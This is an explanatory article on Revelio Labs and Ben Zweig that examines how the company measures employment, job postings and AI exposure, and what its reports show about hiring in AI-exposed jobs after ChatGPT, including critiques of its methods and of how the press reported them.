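# Ben Zweig and Revelio Labs on hiring in AI-exposed jobs after ChatGPT

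## Revelio Labs, its data and what it counts

The economist Ben Zweig founded and runs Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. The company collects public online profiles and job advertisements, uses them to count who works where and which jobs employers want to fill, and sells the results. Since 2023 its economists have also published reports on jobs whose tasks generative AI could do (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request). The reports bear on a dispute over whether employers cut back hiring in those jobs after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The answer depends heavily on which measure is used, because the numbers of job advertisements, new hires and people in work can move in different directions.

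Zweig came to the subject through labour economics. According to his CV (Zweig, 2018), he completed a doctorate at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in 2015, with a dissertation on social mobility. He also worked for an emerging-markets fund and then spent just over three years in IBM's Chief Analytics Office, where he became a managing data scientist. He has taught at New York University's Stern School of Business since 2017. In an interview, ai:sight's *Defining jobs in an AI era*, he said he was used to neatly categorised data from finance. At IBM, where he eventually ran the workforce analytics group, he found that the personnel data had no consistent categories, and people doing similar work at other companies had the same problem. He started Revelio to build a "Bloomberg Terminal for labor markets", a reference to the data screens that traders use.

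Revelio Labs' *Company Overview* lists investors, corporate strategists, HR teams, academics and governments among its customers. One customer, a university library, had licensed six datasets by August 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *New Data* (2025). Revelio gives away some monthly totals but sells the detailed data behind its reports, so a striking report also advertises the product. This commercial interest is no reason to disbelieve the figures, but selling the data means few readers can recompute them. Academics with a licence can, and several have written papers using the same records. Such papers can be used to check Revelio's conclusions, but any faults in the underlying profiles and job advertisements affect them too.

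Zweig speaks for the company in interviews, but most of the reports are by its economists Lisa Simon (the chief economist), Hakki Ozdenoren and Zanele Munyikwa. Their reports don't necessarily reflect his views.

### From a profile to a headcount

Revelio Labs first collects workers' profiles from the web, according to its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). The profiles come from several networks, and Simon (2024) lists LinkedIn, Xing, Maimai and Jobcase in a set of conference slides, *Measuring AI exposure using work activities from online profiles and job postings*.

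A model then checks for signs of a fake account, such as too few connections for the person's seniority, very frequent job changes, digits in the name or missing dates. Another program looks for duplicate profiles. Comparing every profile with every other would take too much computing, so the program first groups profiles with similar names, education or work histories, and compares only within each group.

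Revelio then links "BofA" and "Bank of America" to a single company number and removes "senior" from the accountant's title, since it scores seniority separately. It turns her title, job description, skills and career history into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It does the same for the occupations in O*NET, the US government's occupation database, and assigns her to the nearest one. This method can group an "Apple Genius" with retail sales associates at other shops. Revelio also breaks job descriptions into activities and matches these to a standard list, which it later uses to score AI exposure.

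Revelio's public statistics exclude freelancers, the self-employed, interns, the military and anyone at a firm with fewer than five visible profiles. About 104 million American profiles remain, roughly 65% of the workforce.

Revelio then corrects for reporting delays and for people without profiles. To correct for delays, it uses a model to compare old snapshots of a company's staff with later ones and estimate how many moves usually come to light afterwards. It then adds the moves that workers have probably made but not yet reported. To account for people without profiles, it weights each worker it finds by one divided by the chance that such a worker appears in the data. For example, if an engineer in California has a 90% chance of appearing, each engineer found there counts as 1.1 workers, and if a nurse in Vermont has a 25% chance, each nurse found there counts as 4. Revelio estimates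 these chances by comparing its own totals with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) by occupation, place and industry. It also scales up individual firms using outside figures such as the staff numbers in their annual filings.

Our accountant has by now become a decimal fraction more than one person in a monthly total for her occupation.

### From an advertisement to a posting

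Suppose the bank wants another accountant and advertises on its own careers page, on LinkedIn and through a staffing agency. Revelio collects all three copies and standardises the role, employer and city. It compares only advertisements that match on those three details and ran over the same dates, give or take two days at either end. For each pair, it counts the character changes needed to turn one advertisement's title, company and location into the other's. If the two are more than 80% alike, it treats them as duplicates and keeps the earliest copy from the best source. It then gives the remaining advertisement an occupation code by the same method as the profile, so that analysts can compare postings with employment.

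Revelio counts a posting as active in every month in which it was online, even if only for part of the month. If Revelio has no removal date for a posting, it keeps counting it as active. The official survey of vacancies, the BLS's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), counts only openings that exist on the last business day of the month and that the employer means to fill within 30 days. Revelio's totals are therefore well above the official ones, and the company relies on the two series moving in a similar direction, not on their levels.

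According to Revelio Labs' *FAQs*, the merged dataset of job postings starts in 2021, although some posting sources go back to 2016. That leaves less than two years of merged postings before ChatGPT. They come from the hiring boom after the pandemic, which makes them an awkward baseline for later postings.

### How postings can fall while headcount rises

A job posting is an advertised vacancy. It shows that an employer wants to hire, and not that it has hired anyone. Headcount is the number of people employed in an occupation or firm at a given time. Revelio updates it each month by adding the people who joined and subtracting those who left. The hiring rate links the two: new starters over a period as a share of the people employed. Revelio uses twelve months, so that

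hiring rate = 100 × (hires in the last 12 months ÷ average headcount over those 12 months).

Moves within the same company do not count as hires. The attrition rate is calculated the same way, but with leavers instead of starters, and subtracting it from the hiring rate gives the growth rate of headcount.

Suppose a hypothetical insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks. In the first year it posts 300 vacancies, hires 200 clerks and loses 200, ending with 1,000. In the second year clerks are more nervous about changing jobs, and only 100 leave. The insurer posts 200 vacancies and hires 150 clerks. Postings have fallen by a third and the hiring rate has dropped from 20% to about 15%, yet the insurer now employs 1,050 clerks. Someone who saw only the postings would think the occupation was shrinking. But a graduate looking for a first job would find fewer openings regardless of headcount.

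Real figures show the same split. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) reported that active postings across the US economy fell 2.4% from September to October 2026, while employment rose by 26,000 jobs. The hiring rate in October was 20.9% and the attrition rate was 20.7%.

The twelve-month window also means that a sudden stop in hiring shows up only gradually, because each new month replaces only one of the twelve. The first hiring rate that covers only months after ChatGPT's release is the one for November 2023.

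### Where the records are weak

Revelio Labs acknowledges that online profiles over-represent white-collar occupations, larger firms and cities, and it weights the profiles to correct for this. If one nurse in four has a profile, each profile gets a weight of 4, which assumes that nurses with profiles change jobs in much the same way as those without. The problem is greater for jobs less exposed to AI, because they include many of the manual jobs that Revelio covers poorly. Most highly exposed jobs are office jobs, where coverage is good.

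Revelio's published weights adjust for occupation, location, industry and company, but not for age or degree subject. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper that uses Revelio's data on the technical staff of large firms, notes that the profiles lean towards younger workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared the graduates in Revelio's data with a national survey and found too many from business and communications and too few from engineering and education. Researchers studying recent graduates therefore have to account for these imbalances themselves. The public statistics also leave out freelancers, so they do not change when a publisher stops commissioning freelance copywriters.

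Revelio Labs's corrected totals agree fairly closely with official ones. The company reports a correlation of 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another with monthly job changes in the BLS's survey of employers. However, Revelio also takes its weights from BLS figures, so the two are not fully independent. Claudia Macaluso, in the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), reports that when a government shutdown halted the official releases in autumn 2025, users could not tell which of two private estimates for September was more accurate. Revelio estimated that the economy had gained 60,000 jobs, while the payroll company ADP, using private employers' pay records, reported a loss of 32,000.

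Late profile updates are a separate problem, and they affect the newest figures most. People are slow to change their profiles, especially after a layoff, and Revelio revisits each profile only occasionally. In a sample of American profiles, *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 58 days between the last capture before an edit and the first one after it. Uncorrected data will always show too few recent hires, which looks the same as a hiring slowdown, and will still count some laid-off workers in the jobs they lost. The correction model adjusts for both by projecting past delays forward, so the last few months of any Revelio series are partly a forecast. Exits into retirement, unemployment or caring may never appear on a profile.

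Job postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because many lead to no hire. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) matched postings to new positions that began within six months at the same company, in the same state, role and level of seniority. Hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. By August 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026), employers needed more than five postings on average to make one hire. The 2023 analysis suggests several causes: employers short of applicants take postings down and repost them, nervous employers slow their hiring but leave postings up, and some employers never meant to hire, since a posting costs little.

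The chance that a job posting leads to a hire has been dropping since before ChatGPT, and by different amounts in different industries, so the same number of postings stands for fewer jobs than it used to. If that chance had been constant, a fall in postings would still track a fall in hiring. But a drop in postings could come from employers removing advertisements that were never going to produce a hire. Posting counts are most useful as an early sign of what employers intend, and headcount then shows whether they acted on it.

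### Exposure and adoption

AI exposure is the share of a job's activities that AI could do or help with. AI adoption is the actual use of AI by workers or firms. Revelio measures the two separately, and both measures start from text.

Revelio Labs measures exposure by asking whether AI could perform each of about 40,000 activities, then averaging the answers for each job, occupation or company. Simon's slides show the instruction used for the 2024 version. Revelio gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, lists of 500 activities and asked it to mark each with a 1 if it could perform the activity instead of a human and a 0 if not. The instruction also told the model to assume that it could not manage teams, deal directly with patients, or do manual work in construction or food preparation. Some of the low scores for nurses, builders and cooks therefore come from these assumptions. The instruction is also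 narrower than the definition on the same slides, which includes work that AI can "enhance" as well as perform. More recently, Revelio Labs has described a sliding score from 0 to 1 for each activity.

Revelio measures AI adoption by searching profiles and job advertisements for mentions of AI tools. The 2024 keyword list includes ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, but also Tableau and Power BI, which are mainly used for charts and reports, so the search picks up a good deal besides generative AI. It also misses people who use a chatbot daily but don't mention it.

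Users also edit their past jobs. Bloom and colleagues, two of whom work at Revelio, found that 19.7% of the users in their sample had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it, and that technology workers did so most. Today's profiles show about 30% more AI work in 2022 than profiles showed at the time. This makes adoption before ChatGPT look higher than it was, and the later rise look smaller.

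A high exposure score does not by itself predict job loss. It combines work that AI might take over with work that it might only speed up, and it does not account for cost, reliability or whether an employer has bought the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five similar outside measures, warns that the categories do not forecast employment or estimate adoption or how many workers AI will replace. The agency adds that such measures treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks and ignore how one task holds up or supports another.

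A paralegal who spends half the week drafting documents and the other half talking to clients has an exposure score of 50%. Drafting software could let the firm manage with fewer paralegals, or it could let each one take on more clients if the firm has clients waiting. The score is the same in both cases. Zweig makes a related point in the ai:sight interview, where he calls "How many jobs can AI automate?" the wrong question because he thinks AI can automate part of every job but never all of it.

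AI could still have affected hiring, however, even if adoption is low. A manager who expects software to do the drafting next year may leave a vacancy unfilled this year, before the firm has bought anything. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses exposure partly to look for this anticipation effect. It measures adoption separately by checking which firms advertise for people to bring AI into their operations.

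## Which jobs the 2023 and 2024 reports rated as exposed

Revelio Labs twice changed how it measured AI's reach into jobs in its first two years of writing about ChatGPT. In March 2023 it counted workers who mentioned AI in their job descriptions. In June 2023 it used exposure scores from three finance researchers, and the jobs rated most exposed were mainly clerical. By November 2024 it had its own score, which rated database administrators among the most exposed.

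### Counting mentions of AI

Revelio Labs' *Has AI Infiltrated Your HR Department?* (2023) came out less than four months after ChatGPT. For it, J. Yan and B. Arslan searched millions of job descriptions on public résumés for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "neural networks". Engineers and scientists had the highest share of positions that mentioned these terms. The share had grown in every job category over the previous few years, and fastest in administrative and sales jobs. Among the administrative positions that mentioned AI, the most common were in HR.

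At best, this measures adoption rather than exposure. Most of the growth must have come before ChatGPT, and fast growth is easy from a low starting point. People who sell chatbots will also mention them as readily as people who use them. Yan and Arslan found that office and sales staff tended to use general terms such as "artificial intelligence", while engineers and scientists listed specific technical skills. They concluded that AI was relieving office staff of repetitive work, but people may just have been adding fashionable words to their profiles.

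Revelio Labs' economists later stated the finding more strongly in *2023 Workforce Insights Wrapped* (2023), writing that HR-related jobs had "outpaced other functions in adopting AI". The March figures support this only as a claim about growth, and only for administrative and sales jobs as broad groups.

### The scores behind the June 2023 list

Revelio Labs switched from measuring AI adoption to measuring exposure to AI in *AI-Exposed Jobs Employ More Women*, published in June 2023. It used scores that Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang had built to study share prices. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), they examined whether companies with more exposed staff gained value when ChatGPT came out, using Revelio's data to count each company's staff by occupation.

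They started from O*NET's task lists, which have about 22 tasks per occupation and 19,265 in all. They gave each task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked whether a worker with a ChatGPT-like tool could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. The model chose one of four grades, which came from earlier work by Eloundou and colleagues:

- E0: no, for example because the task is physical.
- E1: yes, with the chat tools that already exist.
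- E2: yes, but only with further software or data, such as a link to a company database.
- E3: yes, but only if the tool can also process images.

An occupation gets full credit for each E1 task, half for each E2 and nothing for E3:

exposure = (N1 + 0.5 × N2) ÷ (N0 + N1 + N2 + N3),

where N1 is the number of tasks graded E1, and so on. A hypothetical clerk with 20 tasks, of which 12 are E1, 4 are E2 and 4 are E0, would score (12 + 2) ÷ 20, or 70%. That is very high. The median was 18% across the 678 occupations that they could match to company staff.

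The model also had to explain each grade, and some of its explanations are odd. It gave E0 to an agricultural engineer's meetings with clients because they need human interaction. But it gave E1 to a teacher's meetings with other professionals about students because the model could help write related emails. Eisfeldt and colleagues ran 100 tasks through the model three times, and any two runs agreed on at least 88% of them. This is good evidence that the grades are consistent, but consistent grades can still be wrong.

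Telemarketers scored 96%, proofreaders 95% and bookkeeping clerks 87%. Of the 20 highest-scoring occupations, 12 belong to the official group for office and administrative support, including typists, secretaries and payroll clerks. Technical jobs also scored high, with computer programmers at 85%, web developers at 81% and information security analysts at 75%. Stonemasons and tailors scored zero.

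In the May 2023 paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues declined to say whether they expected AI to replace exposed workers or make them more productive. In a later version, they tried to separate the two by checking whether the exposed tasks were core or supplemental to a job. They concluded that the evidence on companies' demand for labour supported the idea that AI replaces workers. Only the original scores were available when Revelio published its June 2023 post.

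### Who held the exposed jobs

Revelio found that the 15 most exposed occupations employed more than 10 million people in the US. Zweig told CNN that 71% of them were women. In *Nearly 80% of women's jobs could be disrupted, automated by AI*, Wallace reported Revelio's figures for the share of women in individual occupations, which ranged from 65% for bookkeeping clerks to 82.9% for bill and account collectors. People of colour made up 32.9% of workers in the 15 occupations, slightly more than the US average.

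Ozdenoren, who spoke to the press about the study, said the gender gap arose because ChatGPT's abilities overlapped most with support jobs, where women are overrepresented, and not because anyone trained it to replace women.

Revelio also found that bookkeeping clerks who left their jobs most often became accountants or auditors, which requires a deeper knowledge of regulation. It worried that clerks who couldn't make that move might struggle to find other work. It also thought AI could take over the dull part of the job and leave clerks with more productive work, if employers and governments paid for training. The data show only where past clerks went, so they don't establish either outcome. Becoming an auditor may not protect clerks either, since Revelio's 2024 score ranked auditors among the most exposed workers.

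Zweig also told CNN that it is "a false perspective" to treat a job's tasks as fixed, because "jobs transform all the time". The Eisfeldt scores treat them as fixed. If bookkeepers stop entering data and spend the time advising clients, their score stays at 87% until someone updates the task list and grades it again.

### How the press reported it

Revelio had worked on the analysis with Bloomberg, which published it first, on 26 May 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Threatened Jobs Are Mostly Held by Women, Study Shows* (2023) opened with the statement, attributed to Revelio, that AI "will disproportionately replace jobs typically held by women". It added that Revelio had used a National Bureau of Economic Research study to identify the jobs "most likely to be replaced by AI". That study, the Eisfeldt paper, took no position on whether AI would replace jobs.

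In the story, Ozdenoren himself spoke more mildly of AI's "impact" becoming skewed along gender lines. But Revelio didn't always distinguish impact from displacement. In its year-end summary for 2023, it put women in support roles at "a higher risk of being displaced", which is close to Bloomberg's version but goes beyond what the scores can show.

In Fortune, Prakash's *'There will be winners and losers'* (2023) correctly reported that women held 71% of the exposed jobs. But it also said that 32.9% of people of colour had the most exposed jobs, when Revelio had found that 32.9% of the people in those jobs were people of colour. Revelio's finding amounts to about 3.3 million of 10 million workers, while a third of all American workers of colour would be more than 15 million.

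Both the CNN and Fortune articles led with a different study, from the University of North Carolina, which found that about 80% of working women were in occupations that AI could disrupt. That study used a much broader definition of exposure, and its figure is a share of working women, whereas Zweig's 71% is a share of the workers in 15 occupations.

The HR association SHRM covered the Revelio study on 18 June 2023 in an article with a section headed "AI Has Already Begun Taking Jobs". The evidence in that section was a layoff count from another firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which linked nearly 4,000 job losses in May to AI, about 5% of the month's total. Revelio had counted who worked in exposed jobs and had not studied job losses. Postings for exposed jobs fell later, but the June analysis contains no evidence on that.

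### Revelio's own score

Revelio Labs' *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job—Unless You Ignore It*, from November 2024, introduced the company's own exposure score, the share of a job's activities that AI can perform or help with. GPT-4o marks each activity 1 if AI can do either and 0 if it can't, and the score is the average of the marks. Auditors scored 60%. If an auditor's job consisted of ten activities, that would mean six were marked 1, perhaps including checking ledgers against invoices and drafting findings, and four were marked 0, perhaps including managing the audit team and inspecting a warehouse.

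The 60% is a share of an auditor's activities, not of their hours. If the four remaining activities take three days of a five-day week, AI can help with only 40% of the working time. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight each task by its share of working time, which they estimate from government surveys of workers.

Database administrators, IT specialists and information security staff ranked highest for exposure, along with financial jobs such as auditing. Restaurant managers and foremen were among the lowest. Adoption was highest in technical jobs, with up to 30% of data scientists using AI. The keywords in Simon's slides include "machine learning", PyTorch and scikit-learn, which data scientists were using to build models long before ChatGPT, so the 30% can't be taken as the share using generative AI.

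Revelio then plotted each role's exposure against its adoption and divided the chart into four groups at the median of each measure. The table gives Revelio's interpretation of each group.

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure** | Most likely to lose work to outside automation, such as legal and customer support roles | Workers become more productive, but employers may need fewer of them |
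| **Low exposure** | Little to fear from AI and little to gain | Ahead of the curve, but with limited gains |

Because the dividing lines are medians, about half of all roles will always count as highly exposed, however capable AI is. The warning about legal and customer support roles is a prediction, since Revelio presented no data on job losses. Some of these roles may only look like laggards, because the keyword search misses any AI use that workers don't mention.

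A study of British civil service jobs, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), sorts highly exposed roles differently. It classifies a role as a candidate for displacement if nearly all of its tasks score high, and as one where AI would assist the worker if some score high and others low, because the worker still has the low-scoring tasks to do. By this method, a customer support job that consists almost entirely of answering routine questions is at risk, whether or not the staff already use AI.

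### Exposure, adoption and pay

Revelio found that jobs with 10 percentage points more exposure paid 25% more. This figure compares different jobs, and doesn't show that a worker's pay rises when AI can do more of their work. Database administrators, for example, earn more than restaurant managers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The Eisfeldt paper compared exposure with wages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found that higher-paid occupations were already more exposed. The exception was office and administrative support, which combined high exposure with low pay.

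The second pay figure, that workers who adopted AI earned 8% more than others in the same job, is harder to dismiss. Revelio took this as a sign that adoption is "highly rewarded". But adopters may have been more skilled or more senior to begin with, or may work for richer companies. Revelio's data include estimated salaries, which depend partly on a position's employer, location and seniority. If the comparison used those estimates, some of the 8% could reflect where adopters work. A better test would follow the same people before and after they started using AI.

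In Revelio Labs' *This Gender Lags Behind in AI Adoption* (2025), published two months later, Simon this time put the premium at 10%. She acknowledged that women might use AI as much as men but mention it less. She also estimated that their lower adoption could mean a 2% pay penalty, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. Women were 0.7 percentage points less likely to adopt AI than men in the same role, or 20% less likely in relative terms, and 20% of the 10% premium is 2%. But the adoption gap deprives only 0.7% of women of the premium, so the average penalty is 0.7% × 10%, or 0.07%.

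In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), Schubert added economic value as a third stage after exposure and adoption, because using a tool may be beneficial or harmful. Revelio's pay figures concern economic value, but its data measure only exposure and adoption.

### Why the top of the list changed

Revelio attributed the new ranking to what people had learned about AI since ChatGPT came out. People had first expected it to affect writers and other creative workers most, but two years later, Revelio said, it was clear that the tools were most useful to people who code or work with data. This is probably partly true, but Revelio had also changed several parts of its method at once.

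| | June 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the tasks** | Official O*NET lists | Activities from online profiles |
| **Model that graded them** | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| **Question** | Would a ChatGPT-like tool at least halve the time? | Could the model do this instead of a human? |
| **Partial credit** | Half, if the task needs further software | None |

Changing the model or the instructions could reorder the ranking of exposed jobs. According to the civil service study, Yin and colleagues gave the Eloundou grading instructions, word for word, to three leading models in 2026, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The civil service researchers ran their own test with the same model throughout and changed only the instructions. When they removed the numeric bands that defined what each range of scores meant, scores fell by 13% on average.

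The weight given to E2 tasks, which AI could help with only through further software, matters just as much. Mouchel and colleagues compared their new index with the original Eloundou scores, which give these tasks half weight, as the Eisfeldt scores do. At that weight, they found fewer exposed workers with the version of their index adjusted to match actual use of the chatbot Claude than with the original scores. When they counted only what AI could do without further software, they found more. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because it depends on how much one wants to count software that nobody has built yet.

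The change of score also affected Revelio's finding about women. In January 2025 Simon reported an average exposure of 21% for men and 14% for women, and women were in the minority in eight of the ten most exposed occupations. The averages cover all workers, including nurses and teachers, while the 71% from 2023 covered only 15 occupations, so the figures don't flatly contradict each other. But the most exposed occupations had gone from mostly female to mostly male in 19 months, far faster than women and men move between occupations. The 2024 score's assumption that AI cannot deal with patients also lowers the average for women, many of whom work in healthcare.

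A rise in an occupation's score between 2023 and 2024 therefore doesn't show that AI got better at the work. Anyone tracking hiring in exposed jobs from before ChatGPT has to choose one score and apply it to every year. With the 2023 list, they would mainly be tracking secretaries and bookkeepers. With the 2024 list, they would mainly be tracking database administrators and IT specialists, whose jobs depend much more on how the technology industry is doing.

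## How job postings and headcount changed after ChatGPT's release

American employers were already cutting back on hiring when ChatGPT came out. The official job openings rate, the share of all filled and unfilled jobs that are vacant, peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, eight months before the release (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). By December 2025 it had fallen to 4%. A fall in postings for AI-exposed jobs therefore means little without a comparison to postings for other jobs over the same months.

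### The slowdown in 2023 and 2024

The August 2023 issue of Revelio Labs' monthly *Workforce Digest* reported that the hiring rate had started to fall in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and was still falling in July 2023. Employers posted 8% fewer new vacancies that July than in June. But workers were also leaving their jobs less often, so headcount was still growing by 2.6%, almost the same rate as a month earlier.

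Active postings fell 3.8% in September and 3% in October, to their lowest level of the year, according to the November issue of Revelio Labs' *Workforce Digest* (2023). A year later, Revelio Labs' *Workforce Digest December 2024* (2024) described hiring and attrition as stable after a decline since mid-2022, but postings dropped again, by almost 12% in November 2024. In December, Revelio Labs counted fewer active postings than a year before in 41 of the 50 states.

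The hiring rates in these digests can only be compared within the same issue, probably because Revelio revised its figures or its method between issues. The rates are 16.1% for July 2023, 18.7% for October 2023 and 12.3% for November 2024. The first two would mean that hiring rebounded sharply in the autumn of 2023, but the November 2023 issue describes hiring as still slowing.

Demand for the particular occupations mentioned in the digests shows no clear pattern by exposure to AI. In July 2023 demand for finance and billing staff rose sharply, although billing and bookkeeping jobs were near the top of Revelio's list of exposed occupations that summer. Demand for data analysts and legal workers slowed, which Revelio attributed to weaker hiring in the information and finance sectors. Even postings for technology workers with AI skills fell steeply in 2023, after a surge in 2021 and 2022. AI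 was unlikely to be replacing the people who build it, so a drop in technology postings that year isn't good evidence that it was replacing other workers.

Revelio Labs appears to have first compared more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT in 2025, looking back over 2022 to 2024. The AI findings in its 2023 summary cover who holds exposed jobs and who uses AI, and its *2024 Workforce Insights Wrapped* covers which occupations are most exposed.

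### The fall in exposed tasks

In May 2025, Revelio Labs' *How AI Is Altering Jobs, Not Eliminating Them* compared job postings by AI exposure, starting from 2010. Demand had grown faster for jobs with low exposure than for jobs with high exposure, but it had grown fastest for jobs that combined high exposure with high adoption. For both to be true, highly exposed jobs in which few workers mention AI must have grown slowly enough to pull down growth for the whole high-exposure group.

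Revelio took the slower growth of exposed jobs as a sign that employers need fewer workers once AI makes each of them more productive. An index that starts in 2010 can't establish this, because nearly 13 of its 15 years came before ChatGPT. The rapid growth of jobs with high adoption also has a simpler explanation, which is that they started from a low base. Few employers were advertising in 2010 for data scientists, the best example of such a job.

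Two weeks later, Munyikwa used a more suitable period in Revelio Labs' *The Tasks You Won’t See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025). She found that the share of activities listed in job postings that AI could plausibly perform fell from 29% in early 2022 to 25.5% in early 2025.

This average can fall in two ways. Employers can advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, which is the mix effect, or they can remove exposed activities from the advertisements for jobs they still want to fill. Munyikwa attributed 84% of the drop to the mix effect and 16% to edited job descriptions. Her post gives no formula, but the standard decomposition is

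change in average exposure = Σ (change in share × average exposure) + Σ (average share × change in exposure).

Each sum runs over all occupations. "Share" is an occupation's share of all advertised activities, and both averages are over the first and last periods. The first sum is the mix effect. In Revelio's figures, the mix effect is 84% of 3.5 points, or about 2.9 points, which leaves about 0.6 points for edited descriptions.

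Suppose employers advertise only for clerks and carers. Clerks start with half of all advertised activities and end with 40%. Meanwhile the exposure of a clerk's job slips from 50% to 48%, and a carer's stays at 10%. Average exposure then falls from 30% to 25.2%, or 4.8 points:

- Mix effect: (−10 points × 49%) + (10 points × 10%) = −3.9 points.
- Edited descriptions: 45% × −2 points = −0.9 points.

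The mix effect makes up 81% of the total here, close to Revelio's 84%. But the clerks' share could have fallen even if employers cut no clerks' vacancies. If they had kept advertising 50 clerks' jobs and advertised 75 carers' jobs instead of 50, the clerks' share would also have fallen from 50% to 40%.

Postings fell almost everywhere. By April 2025 there were roughly 40% fewer active postings than at the start of 2022, according to Revelio Labs (2025). Employers therefore almost certainly advertised fewer exposed jobs, but the decomposition can't separate weak demand for those jobs from stronger demand for others. In its digests, Revelio identified healthcare as a main source of new jobs in late 2023 and construction, helped by federal spending, as one in 2024. Growth in either sector would lower average exposure even if ChatGPT had no effect on hiring.

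Another difficulty is that the decline is measured from early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. Revelio Labs describes the decline as steady. If it was, about one of the 3.5 points came before the release.

### What employers removed from job descriptions

The edited descriptions are closer to what people usually mean by AI taking over tasks. Data and document clerks saw the largest change. The exposed share of their advertised activities fell by 8.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. The activities that disappeared most often from the affected jobs included processing financial transactions, handling tax and insurance matters, and reconciling balance sheets. Software could plausibly take over this work, though some of it could have gone to older kinds of automation, which Revelio also mentions.

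Other results fit less well. Business executives and shift supervisors came right after the clerks, and aerospace maintenance technicians were also in the top five. Food and hospitality cut more exposed activities from its advertisements than almost any other industry. Chatbots may have changed the work of aircraft mechanics by 2024, but employers may also have shortened their advertisements, or different employers may have been advertising. Revelio Labs went too far in claiming that the results reveal "exactly which day-to-day activities are being automated", because an advertisement doesn't show who or what does the work it no longer mentions.

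A later Revelio figure is compatible with the 84% finding, although the two seem to conflict. Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (August 2026) reported that 94% of the recent change in work activities was happening within occupations. That figure covers every change in the mix of activities over a year, whether or not AI could do them. If clerks stop filing invoices and start drafting letters, and AI can do both, the whole change counts towards the 94% but none of it counts towards the fall in exposure. The mix of activities can therefore change mostly within occupations while average exposure falls mostly because employers advertise different occupations.

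### The 19% figure in the press

According to the June post, Business Insider had featured the findings. The press spread a figure of a 19% fall in three years, which doesn't match the post. Going from 29% to 25.5% is a relative fall of 12%. A relative fall of 19% from 29% would have ended at 23.5%.

Ynetnews' *AI is wiping out entry-level jobs* attributed the 19% to Munyikwa but described it as a drop in listings for jobs involving tasks that AI can perform. That description is probably wrong, because if all active postings fell by roughly 40% and exposed ones by only 19%, the exposed jobs' share of postings would have risen by about a third. The 19% makes more sense as a relative fall in the share of exposed tasks, perhaps measured from a different month or with a different version of the data. The June post doesn't contain the figure, so neither reading can be checked against it.

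Ynetnews also reported that Munyikwa had concluded that companies were choosing not to hire for work that AI can do. A fall in openings for exposed jobs supports this conclusion only to the extent that it exceeds the fall in other openings. Revelio published figures for both groups two months later.

### Entry-level jobs and the August 2025 regression

In Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (August 2025), written in collaboration with Bloomberg, Simon divided postings by seniority as well as exposure. The entry-level jobs were all in roles that usually require at least some college. The table shows how far postings had fallen since January 2023.

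| | High exposure | Low exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry-level jobs** | Over 40% | 33% | Over 7 points |
| **Other jobs** | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

Exposed jobs did worse at both the entry and experienced levels, but seniority mattered more than exposure. Postings for entry-level jobs with low exposure fell further than postings for experienced workers in highly exposed jobs. The gap between high and low exposure was, if anything, larger among experienced workers. These figures alone don't support the conclusion that AI was a particular problem for entry-level workers.

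Simon based that conclusion on a regression, a statistical method she used to estimate how postings vary with exposure while holding constant industry, month and the general trend over time. An exposure 10 percentage points higher was associated with 11% fewer postings for entry-level jobs and 7% more for other jobs. Simon's example compares financial controllers, with an exposure of about 40%, and project administrators, with about 30%. According to the regression, demand for controllers is 11% lower than demand for administrators at entry level and 7% higher above entry level.

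Exposure is associated with weaker demand for experienced workers in the table but stronger demand in the regression. Simon acknowledged the apparent conflict and attributed it to the regression's controls, which is at least partly right. Many exposed jobs are in technology, where employers cut hiring of all kinds, and those cuts add to the fall in exposed jobs in the table. The regression compares jobs within the same industry, which removes much of that effect.

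There is another reason why the two can differ, which has nothing to do with the economy. The table measures how much postings changed, while the regression, as Simon describes it, measures which roles have more postings. Take two hypothetical jobs for experienced workers:

| | January 2023 | Mid-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-exposure job** | 1,200 postings | 876 postings | −27% |
| **Low-exposure job** | 1,000 postings | 840 postings | −16% |

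The exposed job lost more postings, as in Revelio's raw figures, but it also had more postings on both dates. A regression on the number of postings would therefore associate exposure with higher demand, and both results would be correct.

The same reasoning weakens the entry-level result. Few companies would hire a beginner as a financial controller, with or without AI. If exposed occupations tend to have few junior positions, the regression would show fewer entry-level postings in them even if nothing had changed since ChatGPT. Showing that demand fell because of exposure would require testing whether the relationship between exposure and postings changed over time, and Simon reports no such test. Her data for this comparison also start in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

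Simon suggested that employers now want experienced staff who can use AI and don't trust beginners with it. Since October 2023, mentions of AI tools had become more common in postings for experienced workers but had barely increased in entry-level postings. His explanation is reasonable if the regression result holds, but it would not explain the 27% fall in postings for experienced workers in exposed jobs.

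### Postings and employment in the 2026 tracker

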